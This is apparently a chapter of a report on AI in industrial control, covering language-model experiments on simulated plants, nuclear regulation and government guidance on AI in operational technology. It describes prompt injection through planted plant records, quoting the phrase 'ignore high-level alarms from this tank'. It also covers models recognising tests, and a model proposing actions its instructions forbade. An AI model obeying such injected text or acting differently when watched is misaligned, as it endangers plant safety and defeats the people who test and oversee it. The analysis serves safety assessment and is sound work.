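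Suppose the AI can now also choose the chlorine concentration, between 0.3 and 1 milligram per litre. Chlorine needs time to kill microbes, so engineers multiply its concentration by the number of minutes the water spends in the tank. In this example, the product must be at least 30, and the calculation leaves out uneven mixing and the gradual loss of chlorine.

| Level | Chlorine (mg per litre) | Minutes in the tank | Result |
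| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8 m | 0.5 | 210 | 105 |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 | 75 | 37.5 |
| 2.8 m | 0.3 | 210 | 63 |
| 1.0 m | 0.3 | 75 | 22.5 |

Either change alone is safe, but together they leave the water poorly disinfected. Every value is within its limit, and the step limit only delays the problem. The second valve doesn't react because it guards against a high level, not a low one. An AI rewarded for saving chlorine and pumping costs could arrive at this combination without any fault or attack.

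Engineers who know about the hazard can add a joint limit. The PLC could calculate the result from the measured flow and return to a fixed level and chlorine dose if the result falls below 40. It has to use the measured flow because a large fire could double the town's consumption and halve the water's time in the tank. Thinking of every such combination is harder. The program in Luo and colleagues' experiments controlled 12 settings, which form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three.

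### Why these processes suited a learned controller

Cooling and distillation are slow enough for a program to check each action and for a person to intervene. The goals were easy to measure, and staff knew most of the limits from years of operation. Each AI chose values for only a small set of numerical settings, so ordinary software could reject a bad value. The same checks could be used with a general-purpose model restricted to those settings. Conventional or manual control was always available. A process that lacks one of these features would need some other protection.

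The published cases are also successes that the companies chose to announce. A company that tried a learned controller and abandoned it would have little reason to publicize that, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these examples. A buyer could learn more from a supplier's record of every return to conventional control, with the reason for each. The buyer could use the frequency of these returns in its own plant's safety case.

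## Language models as plant advisers and controllers: what the experiments show

Plants accept a new component once it has passed its tests. Engineers certify and install a relief valve after testing it at its rated pressure, because they expect it to open at the same pressure in service. The learned controllers at Google and ENEOS Materials output a few settings, which ordinary software could check against fixed limits. A language model can also advise on an alarm nobody anticipated, so it is harder to decide which tests it would have to pass.

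Researchers have tried language models on laboratory equipment, simulated plants and recorded data. None of the experiments below put one in charge of a working industrial plant.

### Two laboratory heaters

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) asked language models to hold the average temperature of two small heaters steady while a fan cooled one of them. The model proposed a power level for each heater, and proposals that failed further checks went back for revision. They compared this setup with a conventional controller.

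The conventional controller had a lower average error than the language models in every comparison. On the real heaters, its error was 0.76 degrees, against 1.03 for GPT-3.5. In simulation, the errors were 0.21 and 0.62, and the newer GPT-4o did worse, at 0.82. The paper's summary describes the performance as "similar", which understates the gap in simulation, where GPT-3.5's error was about three times as large as the conventional controller's.

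Decisions on the real heaters took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The temperatures kept changing in the meantime, so revised proposals were often based on old readings and needed further revision. Some proposals also contained plausible errors. One gave both heaters equal power even though one heater was already hotter. Another included an energy calculation that omitted the heat lost to the air. One temperature forecast was 3.3 degrees too high after only 30 seconds.

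In a separate task, the models had to find a route on a map of up to 25 plant states, from a faulty state to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five corrections. But a standard route-finding algorithm solves this problem exactly and almost instantly, so a plant wouldn't need a language model for it.

### Simulating an action before allowing it

A large tank changes slowly enough for a program to try out an action in a simulation first. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, built such a check around Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They used recordings from SWaT, an experimental water treatment plant for security research, and altered one tank's recorded level to imitate attacks. Each of the 15 trials worked like this:

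1. A forecasting network predicts the tank's level.
2. If the forecast passes 1,000 millimetres, Gemini proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration.
3. A program rejects plans outside the permitted range, subtracts the drained water from the forecast and picks the plan with the lowest peak.

The researchers counted a breach as prevented if the altered forecast stayed below 1,000 millimetres. The system prevented five breaches, compared with four and two when the researchers used older forecasting networks in the first step.

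This is weak evidence that the system works better. Each network made its own forecast, so the three versions were not tested on the same breaches. The main system predicted eight breaches and prevented five, while the version that prevented four had predicted only those four. No trial drained any real water, and the check assumed that draining 40 millimetres per step for ten steps lowers the level by exactly 400 millimetres, regardless of inflow.

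Gemini sometimes proposed adding water to a tank that was about to overflow, although its instructions forbade this. A rule that accepts only drainage would block such a plan without a simulation.

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) adds a time limit to a similar design. A program simulates each recovery plan the model proposes, and if no plan passes in time, a safety fallback takes control.

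### Rules for admitting advice

A correct diagnosis can still lead to a bad action, so *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the action separately, with five pass-or-fail checks. For each check, the table adds an example of advice that would fail it at the waterworks.

| Check | Advice that would fail |
| --- | --- |
| The record is complete and valid | "Close the valve", without saying which |
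| The evidence is current and trustworthy | A diagnosis based on a sensor already marked as faulty |
| The advice addresses the relevant hazard | A response to a high-level alarm that ignores overflow |
| The adviser has the authority and has followed procedure | A change to the chlorine dose without the required approval |
| The predicted consequences are acceptable | A plan under which the simulated tank overflows |

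Advice that fails one check receives no score, however well it does on the others. This is much closer to a plant's safety rules than an average benchmark score is. Advice can also pass by telling staff to wait, verify a reading or call a supervisor when the evidence is poor. A plant may reduce the model's authority during an emergency, but the model can't extend it by arguing for more.

The August 2026 release includes no language model results. It covers a reactor and a distillation column, and the same team wrote both sets of rules. Some of the team work for the company Refiant. If the engineers leave a hazard out of the rules, dangerous advice can pass every check.

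In *OperAItor*, two members of the team tested similar checks on a simulated plant with a reactor and distillation column, using 20 fault scenarios (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026). The agent could change set points and production rates or start spare pumps, but could not override the safety system. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The table shows the number of stops with each model and type of check.

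| Model | No check | Second call to the same model | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Most of the improvement came from having an agent at all. But the baseline had neither a human operator nor a program that starts the spare pump when the main one fails, and the agents recovered most reliably from failed pumps. A few lines of PLC code could have produced some of the same improvement. The researchers ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance. A second call to the same model was an unreliable check, which fits the earlier argument that two copies of a model share their mistakes.

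In one scenario, a tank was leaking, and the GPT-5 nano agent, running without the simulation check, lowered the tank's target level, so the controls drew out even more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes with no agent. With the check, the agent cut production instead and kept the plant running until the leak ended.

The researchers also paused the simulated plant while the models worked. After one pump failure, the plant would stop within seven minutes. Mistral 7B with the simulation check took almost seven minutes per decision on average, so on a running plant its advice would probably have come too late. GPT-5 nano without a check took eight seconds.

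### Different answers to the same question

Whether a command is safe can depend on the machine's state. An operator may set a machine to 100 revolutions per minute when its light curtain, a protective beam, is clear, but not when someone has broken the beam. For *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) wrote 15 pairs of cases in which the same command is safe in one state and unsafe in the other.

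Four small models first received the command without the machine's state, so they could not reliably answer both halves of a pair correctly. One model allowed every command and another refused them all. Once the models had the state and the rules, they got 0, 4, 11 and 13 of the 15 pairs right. An ordinary program got all 15 right, partly because its rules also defined the correct answers.

The researchers asked each question five times and took the most common answer. Even so, two models occasionally gave different majority answers to identical prompts.

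The test also shows how an acceptance score can mislead. Of the researchers' 50 test cases, 33 were unsafe, so a model that refused everything scored 66 per cent without distinguishing safe cases from unsafe ones. Testing with pairs of opposite cases, one safe and one unsafe, exposes such a model immediately.

### Newer models on a simulated chemical plant

Most of the models so far were small or old. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested newer ones on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since 1993. The models could adjust set points within limits, activate ready-made protective controls, run approved procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing. A program checked every action, partly by simulation. Alhazmi works for the Saudi chemical company SABIC.

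Each of the 13 scenarios ran three times with different measurement noise. The basic controls kept the plant within its limits in 24 of the 39 runs. Claude Sonnet-5 at its high reasoning setting did so in all 39, as did DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which cost about 7 cents per run.

This is the best result for language models in any of these experiments, but conventional software matched it. A control system designed by experts also managed all 39 runs, and a scripted table of rules kept the plant within its limits too. Sonnet-5 was better at finding the cause, identifying the fault in all 15 runs where the basic controls had failed, while the rule table identified it in only two. Sonnet-5 was also cautious, feeding in about 19 per cent less of one raw material than the expert system.

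At 95 per cent confidence, fifteen successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent, and these runs covered only five different problems. Sonnet-5 also failed once at its low reasoning setting, when it misdiagnosed the fault as a sticking valve and the plant stopped. At the high setting it correctly identified the cause as an imbalance in the raw materials. A plant that accepts a model therefore has to keep the model's settings unchanged, as well as its version.

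| Study | Models | First released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vyas and Mercangöz, heaters | GPT-3.5; GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and 3.2 | 2022; 2024 |
| Vyas and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini; GPT-4.1-mini | 2024; 2025 |
| Gopali and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2025 |
| Vyas and Mercangöz, distillation | Mistral 7B; Llama 3.2 3B; Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano | 2023; 2024; 2025 |
| Taukoor and colleagues | Mistral 7B; Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B; Mistral Small 24B | 2023; 2024; 2025 |
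| Alhazmi | Claude Sonnet-5, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On sale by July 2026 |

The failures of GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 are therefore poor evidence of what current models can do, though newer models can still respond slowly, give inconsistent answers or lack information they need.

### An agent that restarts live equipment

The experimental defence mentioned earlier, which decides whether to restart a live process, is a reinforcement-learning system, not a language model. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes training it on a software replica of a network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds it estimates how far an attacker has got and may reset a computer, a tank's process or the whole system.

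In 20 test runs against each of three attack strategies, the best version performed almost as well as an agent that could see the attacker's every move. But as Pogorelec points out, it relies on a model of how the attacker behaves. The researchers did not test it on other networks or kinds of attack.

How readily the agent restarts equipment depends on the penalties the researchers chose. It loses 10 points for each 30-second period with a tampered tank and 3 points for resetting the tank's process. If it considered only one period, it should reset as soon as it estimated that tampering was more than 30 per cent likely (3 / 10). At a refinery, where an unnecessary restart might endanger people, that threshold could be far too low. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet included operational safety. A plant could leave out the automatic reset and show operators the estimated probability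 that an attacker controls each computer.

### From an alarm to a valve

Suppose the level in a town's water tank reaches 3.2 metres at night and sets off an alarm. Water is flowing in at 200 cubic metres an hour, and the town is using 80.

1. The PLC starts to close the inlet valve.
2. A language model reads the alarm, recent measurements and maintenance records. One record says the level sensor reads 40 centimetres too high. A technician corrected this the next day but noted it in another file.
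3. The model advises the operator that the true level is about 2.8 metres, cites the record, and recommends holding the valve open to prepare for the morning demand.
4. The operator has found the model's advice reliable for months. She switches the valve to manual and holds it open.
5. With a floor area of 100 square metres, the tank rises by 2 centimetres a minute. It reaches 3.5 metres after 15 minutes, and the separate safety sensor closes the second valve.

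The safety system prevents a flood, but it should not have had to act. An ordinary program could have rejected the advice without deciding whether the sensor was right, because the advice was bad either way unless someone planned to close the valve in time. Even if the true level were 2.8 metres, holding the valve open would take the tank to 3.5 metres, after 35 minutes instead of 15.

### Instructions hidden in records

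An attacker could cause the same sequence by planting the false maintenance record. The attacker might also use prompt injection, with a sentence such as "ignore high-level alarms from this tank". Supplier manuals, emails and even alarm descriptions can contain such text, and language models cannot always distinguish it from genuine instructions.

Misra and colleagues recommend judging evidence by its source rather than by any claims it contains about itself. In the distillation experiment, the rule checks applied this principle by requiring evidence from the plant's own measurements and stored knowledge, not just a model's diagnosis. This helps against a forged maintenance note but would not have helped at Natanz, where the measurements were false.

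Claims of approval need a similar check. Taukoor and colleagues point out that text can show that somebody claims approval, but not that the approval is real. The program that admits a command should look for the approval in the plant's permit system, which the model can't edit.

These experiments provide little evidence of how often hidden instructions would work in a plant. The first release of ADMITBench has no separate set of deliberately misleading cases, and the faults in the distillation experiment came from equipment and sensors, not attackers. Until someone measures this, an owner should assume that anyone who can write to the documents the model reads can influence its advice.

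### When operators stop checking

Many proposals rely on an operator to catch bad advice. Operators are less likely to catch it if the advice is usually right, because checking starts to feel like wasted effort. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily automation bias. Fluent explanations may make it worse.

A more accurate model need not make a plant safer, because its operator may come to trust it and catch fewer of its errors. As an invented example, suppose a model advises on 1,000 alarms a year and is wrong about 5 per cent of them. A careful operator who catches 80 per cent of those 50 errors lets 10 through. If a better model is wrong about only 2 per cent of the alarms, but its more trusting operator catches only 20 per cent of those 20 errors, 16 get through.

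None of the control experiments included operators who could accept or reject the advice. Misra and colleagues say automation bias needs to be studied with real operators. A plant could start by including some advice its engineers know is wrong in training simulator sessions and counting how often operators accept it. It could also ask operators for their own diagnosis before showing them the model's, much as Barrett and colleagues initially hid a coding agent's explanation from reviewers.

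### Models that recognise tests

Functional safety deals with random failures, which happen when hardware wears out or breaks, and systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or software. Engineers estimate the rate of random failures by testing many parts. Systematic failures recur under the same conditions, so a test that recreates those conditions will reveal them. Neither kind of failure depends on whether the component can detect that it is being tested.

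Some language models can recognise when they are being tested. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than its other recent models did, and said this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from the same month, also describes more signs that the model recognised evaluations. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in a test.

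Those evaluations tested alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and not advice about valves. A model that notices a test may still give the answer it would have given anyway, but plant operators can no longer assume this. Volkswagen's diesel cars showed the danger, because their software recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

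This weakens the arithmetic behind an acceptance test. If a model passes n tests but recognises a fraction q of them, only the remaining tests are sure to represent normal use. With 95 per cent confidence, its failure rate in use is then below about

3 / ((1 − q) × n).

After 3,000 faultless tests, the upper limit on the model's failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is one in 1,000 if the model recognised none of them as tests. If it recognised 90 per cent, the limit rises to one in 100. The plant's operators don't know what share the model recognised, and they can't rely on asking it.

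Plant simulations may be easy to recognise. In the distillation experiment, the first fault always occurred ten minutes after the start. Many published papers describe the Tennessee Eastman process, and some of them may be in a model's training data.

A better test is to run the model alongside the operators on live data for several months, without letting it act, and compare its advice with what they do. Serious emergencies will be too rare to appear in that time, so engineers could also replay recorded ones through the same data link at irregular times. Neither method guarantees that the model will behave the same once its advice has consequences. The plant should therefore keep reviewing the model's advice after acceptance, and its protective systems should not depend on the model's behavior.

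### Which roles the evidence supports

Finding documents is the easiest role to justify because the operator can open the cited page and check it. None of these experiments measured this role separately. The assistant should show the date of each record and any later corrections, which would have exposed the mistake about the level sensor.

Language models can also help engineers prepare simulations. In *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, Liang and Groll (2026) connected a language model to a commercial process simulator so that engineers could give it tasks in plain language. They found the model useful for analysis but still prone to oversimplification and calculation errors, so an expert has to supervise it. Engineers can catch those errors before the work affects the plant.

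The experiments give better support for diagnosis. Sonnet-5 found the cause far more often than the rule table did. In the distillation experiment, GPT-5 mini ranked a true fault first in 18 of 20 scenarios, and a simple program did so in 14. But both included a true fault in their top three suggestions every time, so an operator willing to check three possibilities might do as well with the simple program.

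A model may also propose changes to set points if ordinary software checks its authority, its evidence and the likely consequences, and an operator has time to refuse. The evidence does not yet support letting a model send commands to valves without such checks, run fast control loops, approve the actions of another copy of itself, or automatically restart a process if the restart could hurt someone.

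Alhazmi's results justify a trial at a real plant, with the model giving advice only. The trial should also include the rule table, because the table kept the simulated plant within its limits and an engineer can read every rule.

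## Nuclear power: AI under the strictest safety rules

A chemical company can often decide for itself whether to try a language model as an adviser. A nuclear plant operator must first show that anything important to nuclear safety is safe enough to use, and the regulator can refuse. This should be hard to show for AI, because its failures are hard to predict. Even so, operators of most of the 94 US power reactors adopted some form of AI in 2026, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). They could do so because the AI has very little authority.

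### How regulators grade equipment

A nuclear plant must be able to stop the chain reaction, cool the fuel (which stays hot long after shutdown) and keep radioactive material contained. The international standard IEC 61226 grades each function by its importance to these tasks. Category A functions, such as automatic emergency shutdown, play the main role in preventing serious accidents. Category B functions support them, for example by keeping the reactor within its normal limits. Category C functions, such as detecting a fire, help indirectly. Regulators expect the most evidence for Category A functions and the least for Category C.

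Plants also have several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. Engineers install spare copies of important devices, add backups that work in a different way, and keep them apart so that one fire can't destroy them all.

A component with an unknown failure rate fits badly into this scheme, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year. Its control rods fail to stop the reaction once in 10,000 demands, and a backup that injects boron, which absorbs neutrons, fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 million years. Now suppose an AI decides when to inject the boron, and nobody can say how often it would decide wrongly. Even if the AI is excellent, the operator can't count the backup in the safety case and has to rely on the rods alone, which fail once in 10,000 years.

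The consultancy Adelard studied this problem for the UK regulator. Its *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) concludes that an AI component can't currently match the reliability of conventional software, mainly because of the difficulties with specifications and testing described earlier.

Adelard doesn't rule out AI in nuclear plants. UK law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so an unreliable AI may be justified if it removes more risk than it adds. A robot that handles radioactive material could be one example, because it reduces workers' exposure to radiation.

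### The joint paper by three regulators

In their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sort uses of AI into four regions by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts. The table adds an example from the waterworks for each region.

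| Region | Harm from a failure | Who decides | What the regulators look for | Waterworks example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Little or none | A person, with help from the AI | Fewest restrictions | Searching old maintenance records |
| Two | Little or none | The AI, with little supervision | An up-to-date model and agreed rules for changing it | Heating the offices |
| Three | Serious | A person, with time to check the output | Thorough checks before anyone uses the output | Drafting the program for the overflow protection |
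| Four | Serious | The AI, with too little time for a person to check | An AI that works properly, or a more robust system that contains its failures | Setting the chlorine dose |

A use of AI that looks harmless can still affect safety. In the regulators' example, an AI recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which is not safety equipment. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop can force the reactor to shut down. The protection system has to act more often even though the AI didn't change it, as with the AI that filled the water tank too close to the top.

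The regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do the job. If an operator uses AI, the regulators suggest using conventional equipment to limit the AI's inputs and outputs. They also warn of common-cause failures if several plants use the same AI. For some uses, they think a failure would be so serious that an operator would find it very hard to justify AI at all.

The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and one country may reject a use of AI that another accepts. It also says that there is no method for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail, and that standards for AI in nuclear plants are unlikely soon.

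### What the regulators have done since

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started by reviewing its regulations and more than 500 guides, and found them generally sufficient for AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The gaps are significant, though. Nuclear Engineering International reports that some guides assume a human operator will carry out an action, and that the guidance on special computations was generally insufficient for judging those that use AI. The NRC is now working with French and German organisations on using language software to analyse plant incident reports, with experts making the judgements.

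The UK regulator went further into particular uses. Over seven months, more than 20 people from ten organisations worked through four industry examples in a "sandbox", where companies and regulators discuss what evidence a new technology would need. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the AI's role in three of them:

| Task | What the AI would do | Target or current accuracy | What else guards against mistakes |
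| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking welds | Sort X-ray-type images into cleared and defective | Find 90 per cent of serious defects, with 95 per cent confidence | A specialist reviews all images with serious defects and a sample of the cleared ones |
| Storing radioactive sludge | Estimate from video how runny the sludge is | Correct on two of every three drops | Qualified staff decide how full to make the container |
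| Sorting solid waste | Pick out particular items by sight | About 80 per cent now | A radiation detector checks the items it picks out |

By the formula used earlier for safety systems, a weld AI that found 29 out of 29 serious defects would meet its target of finding 90 per cent. This is also the industry's current standard, so an AI that meets it isn't necessarily worse than a human inspector. But if a construction project has 50 serious defects, an AI that finds exactly 90 per cent of them will clear about five. A specialist who re-examines one in 20 of the cleared images has less than a one-in-four chance of finding any of those five. The developers trained and tested the AI only on images with defects, so their tests didn't measure how often it would reject a sound weld.

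The waste sorter has a similar weakness. The detector checks what the AI picks out, so it may not find radioactive items that the AI misses. The developers want to match the present manual process, which sends no items to the wrong place. They have a strong reason to try, because the UK's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that automated sorting could save more than £400 million.

ONR found no fundamental conflict between these plans and its rules, but this isn't an approval, and a separate team would assess any real application (ONR, 2026). Canada's regulator seems to have issued no further guidance on AI since the joint paper.

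### What authority AI has at nuclear plants

The best-known use is at Diablo Canyon in California, where the utility PG&E installed Neutron Enterprise, a system from the start-up Atomic Canyon. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes it as reportedly the first generative AI on site at a US nuclear plant. Staff use it to search millions of pages of regulations and technical reports. According to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, the system turns scanned pages into text, retrieves relevant passages and uses them to produce an answer. PG&E hoped to cut search times from hours to seconds.

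The system can't operate equipment. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) says it helps workers navigate documents, and reports that some lawmakers and AI experts wanted more safeguards in case its role grew. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that Atomic Canyon and three industry bodies offered a related assistant, NIVA, to plants across the country in August 2026.

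Even a search tool can belong to two of the regulators' regions, depending on its use. A mistake does little harm when a worker is looking for a training manual. But if an engineer needs every past fault in a cooling pump, missing one could affect the maintenance of safety equipment, which puts that use in region three. The plant therefore has to decide which searches need a second method, such as checking the original index.

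Atomic Canyon's public position on future uses has varied. Before the launch, executives from the company and Diablo Canyon told Utility Dive that the system could eventually play a more direct role in operations. In October 2026, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said that AI would not make operating decisions in the short or long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026).

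Some tools deal more directly with the reactor. Blue Wave AI Labs and two plant operators developed one that forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors, according to ANS's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. These limits keep the fuel from overheating. The tool doesn't set the reactor's power.

Engineers at Purdue University have adjusted a research reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first in the United States (Patel, 2026, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*). Automatic control need not involve AI, so the test is weak evidence about learned controllers. Purdue's reactor also produces only about 10 kilowatts of heat, whereas Diablo Canyon generates 2,256 megawatts of electricity. Microsoft and the US Department of Energy want to use AI for reactor control, but their work is at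 national laboratories (Larson, 2026, *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*).

### The dispute over faster licensing

AI companies need electricity for their data centres, and many want it from new reactors. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order to reform the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The order names AI among the industries nuclear power could supply, and it requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

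Supporters of faster licensing can point to the cost of licensing. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) reports that licensing took the small-reactor developer NuScale seven years and cost $500 million, compared with a suggested goal of $10 million. He finds that exchanges of information between applicant and regulator dominate the process, which is the kind of work language models do well. In *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, Graham (2026) reports that an NRC official said AI was already shortening reviews.

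In one trial, AI took a day to produce a 208-page licensing document that the Department of Energy says usually takes a team four to six weeks. But the AI was converting an existing safety analysis into the NRC's format, so it saved writing time without adding evidence that the reactor was safe. The day also doesn't seem to include all the checking, because ANS's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) lists a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies as a priority for the next stage. Six weeks is less than 2 per cent of seven years, although an application contains many such documents.

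A rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 is a better case for speed. It lets applicants use test results from reactors built under Energy Department or military programmes. Four advanced reactors authorised by the Energy Department had started a chain reaction by 4 July, according to Patel (2026) in *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*. Applicants must still meet every requirement and identify any differences from the tested reactor in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The rule saves time by avoiding repeated tests, but applicants still have to prove that their reactors are safe.

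The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large AI companies, argues in *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) that demand from those companies is weakening the rules. Its strongest evidence is the content of the government's orders. The institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* points out that they gave the White House more control over the regulator, imposed deadlines and told the regulator to consult the defence and energy departments about radiation limits. Both departments have reasons to want AI deployed quickly, and the institute says they lack relevant experience with such limits.

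Britain is moving in a similar direction. The UK government is giving the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) a legal duty to support growth, climate and security goals, and wants safety standards applied in proportion to cost. ONR has promised to be "less risk-averse and more open to innovation".

These changes are good evidence that regulators are under pressure, but they don't show that anyone has licensed an unsafe reactor. AI is only one of the governments' reasons for wanting more nuclear power. The effect of the 18-month deadline depends largely on what the NRC does if an applicant's proof is still incomplete when the time runs out. If it refuses the licence, the deadline mainly pushes applicants to prepare better, but if it feels obliged to approve, the operator no longer has to prove safety first.

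The AI Now Institute also wants to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. Its paper *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that even tiny errors could lead to a catastrophe. Part of its evidence is a 2024 test of short factual questions, which predates current models and doesn't measure how well they work from documents they are given. A ban would also rule out low-risk uses, such as finding two sections of an application that contradict each other. Using AI is riskier if the applicant and the regulator use the same model, because one copy may miss the other's mistakes.

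Staff may also lose the skills they need to check AI's work. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) raises this risk for regulators and researchers as well as plant operators. A regulator that uses AI to review applications faster still needs people who can find the errors themselves.

### Which nuclear methods other industries could afford

The regulators' sorting method costs almost nothing, so a waterworks could use it. No waterworks could spend $500 million and seven years on a licence, and doing so for a tool that searches maintenance records would be absurd. To find the few uses that deserve expensive proof, an owner needs to ask what harm a wrong output could do and whether someone would have time to catch it.

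Owners can also copy the practice of giving an AI no credit in the safety case until someone has evidence of its failure rate. They can still use the AI if the plant's other protection is good enough without it.

For more dangerous uses, owners could share the cost of an independent assessment. If assessing one model costs $5 million and 100 waterworks use the result, each pays $50,000. As with pooled test records, this works only if the model's version stays fixed. The NRC's October rule suggests how to share evidence between sites that aren't identical. A waterworks fed by a river could use results from one fed by a borehole, list the differences that might affect safety, and pay only for tests of those.

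A sandbox is cheaper than a full assessment, but ONR found that it takes considerable effort from everyone involved and often needs outside funding. Small water companies would probably need their regulator or trade association to organise one.

Nuclear methods can also keep out equipment that would have made a plant safer. The British approach partly avoids this by comparing the risk with AI to the risk without it. For example, if a chemical company sends people into a tank full of toxic fumes to inspect it, a robot that misses some cracks may still be the safer choice, as long as another check would find them before the tank failed.

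## Government guidance on AI in operational technology, and who disagrees

Engineers are used to standards, such as IEC 61508 for safety systems, that specify what they must prove before they install something. Nuclear operators also face a regulator that can refuse permission. Owners of other plants have mostly voluntary advice on AI. CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies published the broadest advice, a set of joint principles for AI in operational technology, on 3 December 2025. The nine agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

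### The four principles

1. Understand AI. Owners should learn how it fails, keep up their staff's manual skills and train them to check its output by other means, such as a separate sensor or their own eyes and ears.
2. Consider whether the plant needs it. Owners should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. In its summary, the NSA advises using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.
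3. Set up governance and testing. Senior managers, engineers and security staff should share the decisions, and a new system should run on test equipment before it goes near the live plant.
4. Build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Owners should list every AI component, record its inputs and outputs, and plan how to bypass it.

Careful plant operators already do most of this for any new equipment. The more specific demands concern who has access to the plant, who makes decisions, and what the supplier must disclose.

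### What the agencies want from owners and suppliers

The agencies prefer the plant to send data out to the AI, for example through a one-way gateway, instead of giving the AI access to the plant's network. The supplier then doesn't need a standing account on that network, so someone who steals the supplier's passwords gets some readings but no route to the valve. However, a person has to carry the model's advice back to the plant.

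The agencies suggest putting recommendations from AI that only advises through the plant's existing management-of-change process. They are more cautious about AI that controls equipment, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. For these systems, they want safety limits or independent sensors that bring in a person at predetermined points. They also say owners should decide in advance how badly the AI may perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation.

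Suppliers should list the software components in their products and disclose where the AI model runs and what they do with the plant's data. They should also tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, which goes further than the usual notices about security flaws. If this had applied to OpenAI in April 2025, the company might have had to tell customers that its testers had doubts about GPT-4o.

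Some control equipment now comes with AI built in, so an owner could acquire AI just by replacing a broken controller. The equipment may also need an internet connection to work. The agencies want the operator to control when the AI features are on, and they tell owners to ask whether the product can run without a permanent connection to the supplier.

The agencies are firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions because they can invent plausible facts. But they don't define a safety decision. Closing the tank's second valve is clearly one. Advising an operator to hold the inlet open during a high-level alarm may not look like one, but in the earlier example that advice left the second valve as the only automatic protection against a flood.

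### The generator example

The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It hopes to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The table shows how the agencies' main demands would apply to a water company with a standby generator at each of its 20 pumping stations.

| Demand | What the water company would do |
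| --- | --- |
| Try established technology first | Check whether a fixed vibration limit would catch most faults |
| Push data out | Send temperature and vibration readings through a one-way link |
| Keep a person in the loop | Have a maintenance planner approve each recommended repair |
| Set a threshold for going back | Return to fixed service dates if too many predictions are wrong |
| Make the supplier disclose | Put the model's location, its components and notice of known faults in the contract |
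| Be able to switch the AI off | Keep the old service schedule ready to use |

This is an easy case because the planner has up to 30 days to question each prediction and the AI does not control any generator. But the agencies describe the risk too narrowly, mentioning only that a company might replace equipment too early. Missing a fault would be worse, because a standby generator has to start in a blackout.

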